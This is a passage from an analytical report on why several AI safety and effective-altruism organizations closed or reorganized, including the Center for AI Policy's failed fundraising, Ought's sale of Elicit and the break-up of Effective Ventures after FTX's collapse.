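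Larsen's departure may have mattered as much as anything the center did afterwards. One reader of the appeal suspected that funders had trusted Larsen personally and lost confidence when he left. Green-Lowe agreed that this was the most important part of the story, but complained that funders had given it far too much weight. If so, the center raised money easily in 2024 partly because funders trusted a founder who was leaving or had already left.

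The funders' replies were short but more informative than Green-Lowe's appeal suggested. He wrote in May that none of them had shared specific criticisms. In its rejection email, which he later published in full, Open Philanthropy praised the center's policy ideas but expressed "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes". It said the center's lobbying record was better than it had first thought but still not strong enough. These criticisms are vague, and Green-Lowe had reason to ask for evidence, but they are about the center in particular. Longview wrote that it had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund.

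Another reader warned that a group every major funder has rejected is a risky choice for a small donor, because funders often know things they cannot say publicly and critics may want to stay anonymous. Hepburn's private donor had reasoned similarly and been wrong, because the LTFF had made no decision. The inference was safer for the center, because several funders had considered its application and rejected it.

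### Whether funders rejected the center or advocacy itself

If funders objected to advocacy in general, they would probably have turned down similar groups too, so Williams searched their published grants for other 501(c)(4) lobbying groups.

| Funder | Response to the center | Other 501(c)(4) groups it is known to have funded |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Declined; doubted its political skill and lobbying record | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
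| Longview Philanthropy | Declined; preferred other AI policy groups | None listed, but it publishes few of its grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Declined in March 2024 with a standard letter | None found |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Had funded it; some recommenders later preferred other groups | Several, including Encode and the Center for AI Safety's action fund |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are the clearest evidence against a general objection to advocacy. The fund had backed the center and kept backing other advocates. One of its recommenders told the center that there were more excellent US policy groups than the fund could support. Another admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington had said, so the fund's judgement depended at least partly on the reputation Green-Lowe thought unfair.

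The LTFF fits his theory better. One of its managers, who had worked at the center until February 2024, told Green-Lowe that political advocacy as a whole seemed unpromising. Another worried that the center was confusing the risk of extinction with the ordinary unreliability of AI. But a third has written that the fund's managers were generally very excited about policy and advocacy work, and often referred projects they could not fund to other donors.

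Open Philanthropy's email cited both its doubts about the center and an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, because their sensitivities and less favorable tax treatment make donations scarce. Its grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation shows that a group could clear that bar. Open Philanthropy grantmaker lukeprog wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, did not want to fund some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, so Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors. The center was nonpartisan, so Good Ventures' restriction probably didn't decide its case. But Open Philanthropy could also have recommended the center to other donors if it liked the center's work and couldn't fund it, and Green-Lowe reported no such help.

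Some readers of his appeal suspected a financial motive, since several large funders had investments in AI companies or close ties to people who did. The evidence for this is weak. Tallinn's money went to the center even though he was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

Most of these funders were willing in principle to support advocacy but paid for very little of it. Williams guessed that about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year went to direct advocacy, though he stressed how rough this estimate was. The center's minimum budget would have taken 8% of that $20 million, so even modest doubts about its competence could have led funders to reject it.

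The center's style of advocacy may also have counted against it. It spoke openly about extinction and asked for mandatory rules, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation works on present harms as well as catastrophic ones. Several people told Williams they would be excited to see a well-run successor with the same message, which would be the best test of whether funders objected to that approach.

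### Arkose and the lack of feedback

Green-Lowe's complaint about how funders decide applies beyond advocacy. He had spent five years helping counties award grants for homelessness services, using a scoring system that applicants could see in advance. A rehousing programme, for example, could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar criteria, so that groups would know what to aim for and could understand a rejection.

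Grantmakers had two main objections. The first was that groups would chase the score, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings if meetings earned points. Green-Lowe replied that funders could score the quality of meetings too. The second objection was that nobody can measure the benefit well enough. An LTFF manager had once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later concluded that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to use their judgement. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why they so seldom shared their judgements with applicants.

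Arkose had the same trouble with funders in 2025, although it did no lobbying. It tried to recruit machine-learning researchers, which funders biased towards research should have liked. That the Center for AI Policy was rejected without explanation is therefore poor evidence that funders were prejudiced against advocates.

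## The board chose to end or remake it: four reorganizations

The Center for AI Policy and Arkose closed because they could not raise money, although their leaders wanted to continue. The leaders or trustees of four other organizations chose to close or reorganize them, some with more freedom than others. The Effective Altruism Foundation had more than a year's spending in reserve when it gave up its name, while the trustees of Effective Ventures had just spent a year dealing with the collapse of FTX.

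### The Center on Long-Term Risk

Jonas Vollmer led the Effective Altruism Foundation and its research arm, the Foundational Research Institute, before they took a single name in March 2020. The institute studied s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for example from conflicts between advanced AI systems. The foundation, based first in Basel and later in Berlin, also raised money from professional poker players, ran animal welfare projects and organized the effective altruism community in German-speaking countries. It launched a ballot initiative in Zurich, after which the city's yearly development aid was set to rise from $3 million to $8 million.

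By 2019 the foundation had made s-risks its main concern. It had handed off its community work in 2018, and its research project on wild animals had merged with another group and become independent. It then moved its headquarters to London to be closer to other researchers.

In its renaming notice, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the institute's old name "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group and noted that UK law protects the word "institute". People also confused the Effective Altruism Foundation with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Staff and friends suggested more than 600 names. The group kept "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. The legal entities kept the name Effective Altruism Foundation, which saved the trouble of renaming them.

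Lack of money did not force any of these changes. In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation reported reserves of about $1.3 million, enough for 15 months, and a new two-year, $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

Funders may have had a milder influence. In 2019 the foundation worked with Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, on guidelines for writing about the far future. In its own version, the foundation asked writers to be more nuanced about pessimistic views, and it expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks. It had already moved from public moral advocacy towards research after feedback from others in the movement, though it said it thought the research was more pressing anyway. A neutral name suited this approach, but there is no sign that a funder asked for one.

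The reorganization was harder on staff than the notice suggests. The foundation admitted it had not foreseen how much the new focus would change everyone's daily work. It also had to put extra effort into the German community in 2019 because the handover had gone less smoothly than it should have.

Jesse Clifton, the main author of the group's research agenda, became research director around the time of the renaming. The Center on Long-Term Risk survived a funding shortfall in 2022. In a summer 2025 update, it announced that Mia Taylor, its interim research director for six months, would leave at the end of August for the Oxford nonprofit Forethought. It is unclear who leads the center in late 2026.

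### Ought and Elicit

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun ran Ought. Its staff built Elicit, a tool that finds research papers and extracts their main information. By September 2023, more than 200,000 researchers were using it every month. Ought sold its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit, and most of Ought's staff moved there.

The sale created a conflict of interest, because people who ran the charity were going to work for the buyer. A low price would have benefited them and their investors at the charity's expense. US law requires a charity to use its assets for its charitable purposes, so it can't sell them cheaply to insiders.

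According to Ought, a board of three people with no conflicts of interest in the new company made the decision. They were Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, both AI safety researchers, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run FHI's Research Scholars Programme. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and got an independent valuation of the intellectual property. An old Ought team page lists Stuhlmüller as a board member alongside Evans and Christiano, so he must have left the board or stood aside before it decided.

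These safeguards were sensible but dealt mainly with financial conflicts. The same team page describes Evans as a collaborator as well as a board member, and Christiano had known Ought since its early days. They were not strangers judging a sale at arm's length, though that doesn't mean they favoured Stuhlmüller. The valuation would be better evidence, but the board's statement gives neither the size of the stake Ought received in Elicit nor the value of what Ought sold, so outsiders can't tell whether the charity got a fair price.

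The board said it sold because Elicit could raise more money as a company and because the stake made the sale a prudent financial decision for Ought. Elicit did raise money right away, announcing $9 million in seed funding led by the investment firm Fifty Years. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among the smaller investors.

Ought seems to have made this choice freely, although Elicit's success in raising money doesn't show whether donors would have funded the same growth inside a charity. If they wouldn't have, Ought had to either sell its product or keep it small. That would be a constraint, but a much weaker one than the Center for AI Policy faced with five weeks of cash.

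The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years and said it might resume work if Elicit returned profits to its investors. Ought no longer controls Elicit, which is privately held. It is unclear what Ought's stake is worth in 2026 or whether Ought has received anything from it.

### The Legal Priorities Project

The Legal Priorities Project never closed. Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez founded it with Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Schuett (now Jonas Freund) to find out which legal research would do the most good. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo provided its early funding. Its researchers argued that international law already obliges states to reduce existential risk. They also surveyed legal academics about protecting future generations and ran a competition on how cost-benefit analysis could account for catastrophes.

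The project then narrowed its work to AI and became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Posts collected on the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* page place the name change between 28 November 2023, when one still linked to the old website, and 7 February 2024, when LawAI advertised a fellowship.

LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* explains the change. After looking at subjects from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, the team became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and that too few people were doing rigorous legal research on it.

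In its 2022 annual report, published in May 2023, the Legal Priorities Project said its staff now expected transformative AI much sooner. It said ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made lawyers and policymakers take the subject seriously, and that researchers increasingly agreed on what might help, such as safety evaluations. The project also expected diminishing returns from more work on future generations in general.

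Another reason given in the report was that, since the FTX crisis, legal academics and policymakers had been less receptive to work based explicitly on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. This made it harder for the project to pursue part of its original purpose, establishing longtermism in law.

LawAI's account of its origins has changed in the same direction. When it launched in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, it traced the idea to the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. It now dates its roots to Harvard in 2019 and does not mention effective altruism. The change could be ordinary editing for a new audience, but it would also make sense if the organization no longer gained much from its association with the movement.

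There is little evidence of financial pressure. Between late 2019 and the end of 2022 the project applied for 14 grants. Funders approved ten in full and three in part, and had not yet decided on the last. The project needed to raise at least $1.1 million to stay the same size through 2023, but it had raised about $1.3 million the year before. The founders seem to have chosen AI mainly on the merits, and to have found the choice easier because longtermism's reputation had been damaged.

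The people stayed too. Winter is still director, O'Keefe is director of research, and Martínez and Freund sit on the board. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025 and spending reached $5.1 million, more than four times the project's 2022 total. Applications for its research fellowships rose from 638 to 6,089 in a year. Almost any competent group working on AI law would have had some of this growth, but it makes the name change look more like an expansion than an ending.

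### Effective Ventures before and after FTX

Effective Ventures is the hardest of the four to classify, because its trustees made their decision after a crisis they had not chosen. It began in 2011 as an umbrella organization for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can. By November 2022 it housed around a dozen projects with a combined budget of more than $100 million.

Neither of its two charities, in the UK and the US, had a chief executive, so volunteer trustees made decisions that a full-time manager would normally make. The UK charity's only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022, and the US charity had no full-time in-house lawyer. Some projects had spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were drawing on general funds that nobody had allocated to them.

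After FTX collapsed, the UK board appointed Howie Lempel as interim chief executive in November 2022, and the US board appointed Zach Robinson to the same role in January 2023. Rob Gledhill later replaced Lempel. When Robinson became head of CEA, one of the sponsored projects, he kept his US post because the board could not find a suitable replacement. He acknowledged that the two jobs could conflict.

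Every trustee who was on either board when FTX collapsed eventually left. Beckstead and William MacAskill had held roles in FTX's philanthropy, so they had to stay out of all board business concerning FTX. Other trustees left because of burnout, disagreements with the leadership or, in one case, a misconduct complaint. Their successors joined boards that met twice a week for many months, even with chief executives in place.

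In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that the two charities had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The UK charity paid about $4.2 million of this, leaving about $22.5 million for the US charity. Robinson said the money had come either from FTX or from donors who knew it would go towards the settlement, so new donations to the projects would not pay for it.

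### What the investigators found

The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, opened a formal inquiry into the UK charity in December 2022. In May 2024 its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX collapsed. They had set aside the FTX money and consulted the National Crime Agency before dealing with it.

The Commission was more critical of how the charity had worked before the crisis. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022. Nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognize such conflicts, although two trustees had roles at organizations that FTX funded. The charity had financial policies but did not follow them consistently or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had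 acted against the charity's interests or that a conflict over FTX money had gone unmanaged.

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the Commission's report as having found "no wrongdoing". The report does not contain that phrase. In it, the Commission praised the trustees' response but also identified weaknesses in the charity's governance. Those weaknesses matter more for explaining why Effective Ventures broke up, because they support Robinson's claim that oversight had not kept pace with growth, and the regulator that identified them had no stake in his decision.

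Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. This does not rule out that people there missed warning signs or handled the donor badly. The work and related legal advice cost more than $750,000. Effective Ventures did not publish the details, partly to protect confidential sources and legal privilege, so outsiders have only its summary and a statement from Mintz.

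### Why the trustees broke it up

The trustees decided in November 2023 to spin out every project. Robinson's main argument was that projects with a common host share legal risk. If one accepted money that turned out to be stolen, the whole charity could face a claim for it. A large charity was also a more attractive target because it had more money.

In the months after FTX collapsed, some people at Effective Ventures wanted to explain publicly what had happened. Other projects had nothing to gain from such statements but would have suffered if a careless remark had helped someone sue, so the charities required all staff to get approval before saying anything about FTX. MacAskill tried several times to publish an account, but the charities' lawyers strongly advised them not to let him. Robinson later thought the policy had damaged trust in the movement, but he was unsure whether it had been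 a mistake.

His second argument was that the trustees gave far more time to Effective Ventures than most charity trustees give, but had to divide it among so many projects that each got less attention than it would from a board of its own. The projects' interests also differed. A grantmaker has to accept some legal risk to do its job, while an educational project may see no reason to share that risk. Most of the projects told the boards that they wanted to leave Effective Ventures.

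Robinson had an interest in this outcome, since he was about to lead one of the projects that would become independent, but the arguments don't depend on his word. Much of what he described would have been true before FTX collapsed. By then the boards had already begun to discuss reforms, though they had done little to carry them out.

Lack of money did not force the break-up either, at least at the UK charity. Its trustees described its finances as satisfactory and its funding as sufficient, and the Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) accounts attribute the expected wind-down to the decision to spin out the projects. But most of the charity's money was reserved for particular projects or tied up in its manor house, Wytham Abbey. At the end of June 2024, its free reserves, the money it could spend on anything, were £1.3 million in deficit. A year later they were £62,563, and the charity had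 written £8.6 million off the value of the house.

The trustees could probably have kept Effective Ventures going. By late 2023 they had settled with FTX's estate and hired lawyers and finance staff, and outside organizations were still asking to join. Robinson thought the movement still needed fiscal sponsors but that starting a new one would be better than repairing Effective Ventures. FTX's collapse forced the reforms but not the decision to break up, though without the collapse the boards would probably have put up with the old structure for longer.

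### The projects leave

Robinson expected the spin-outs to take one or two years. Giving What We Can was among the first to spin out. The table gives the dates for other main projects at the UK charity.

| Project | What it does | Date of departure |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Research and training on AI governance | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | Research on the transition to superintelligent AI | 28 February 2025 |
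| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | Online fellowship for teenagers | 11 April 2025 |
| CEA, with EA Funds | Community building and grantmaking | Planned for 1 July 2025, but delayed |

Now that the projects are independent, a lawsuit against one should no longer endanger the rest, but many of the same people and the same funder still influence several of them. 80,000 Hours set up two new entities, and Anna Weldon, who is CEA's chief operating officer and used to be on Effective Ventures' US board, sits on the boards of both. Another 80,000 Hours director works at Open Philanthropy, as does one of the three trustees of Effective Ventures' UK charity.

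CEA and EA Funds went against the general trend by leaving as one organization. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Parikh, Robinson and Howie (2025) explained that EA Funds had only two full-time employees to handle a turnover of at least $10 million and complex rules in several countries. They said it would be more likely to survive inside CEA, and that the two would need only one set of legal entities. They conceded that the merger could make it harder for projects that competed with CEA to get funding. The two had been a single project until 2020, when they separated so each could concentrate on its own work.

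Before he closed the Long-Term Future Fund, Parikh found that the merger had also left a small version of the problem Robinson had wanted to end.

The UK charity still existed on 29 January 2026, when a trustee signed its latest accounts. Robinson had thought both charities would probably wind down gradually and dissolve, but it is unclear whether either had done so by late 2026.
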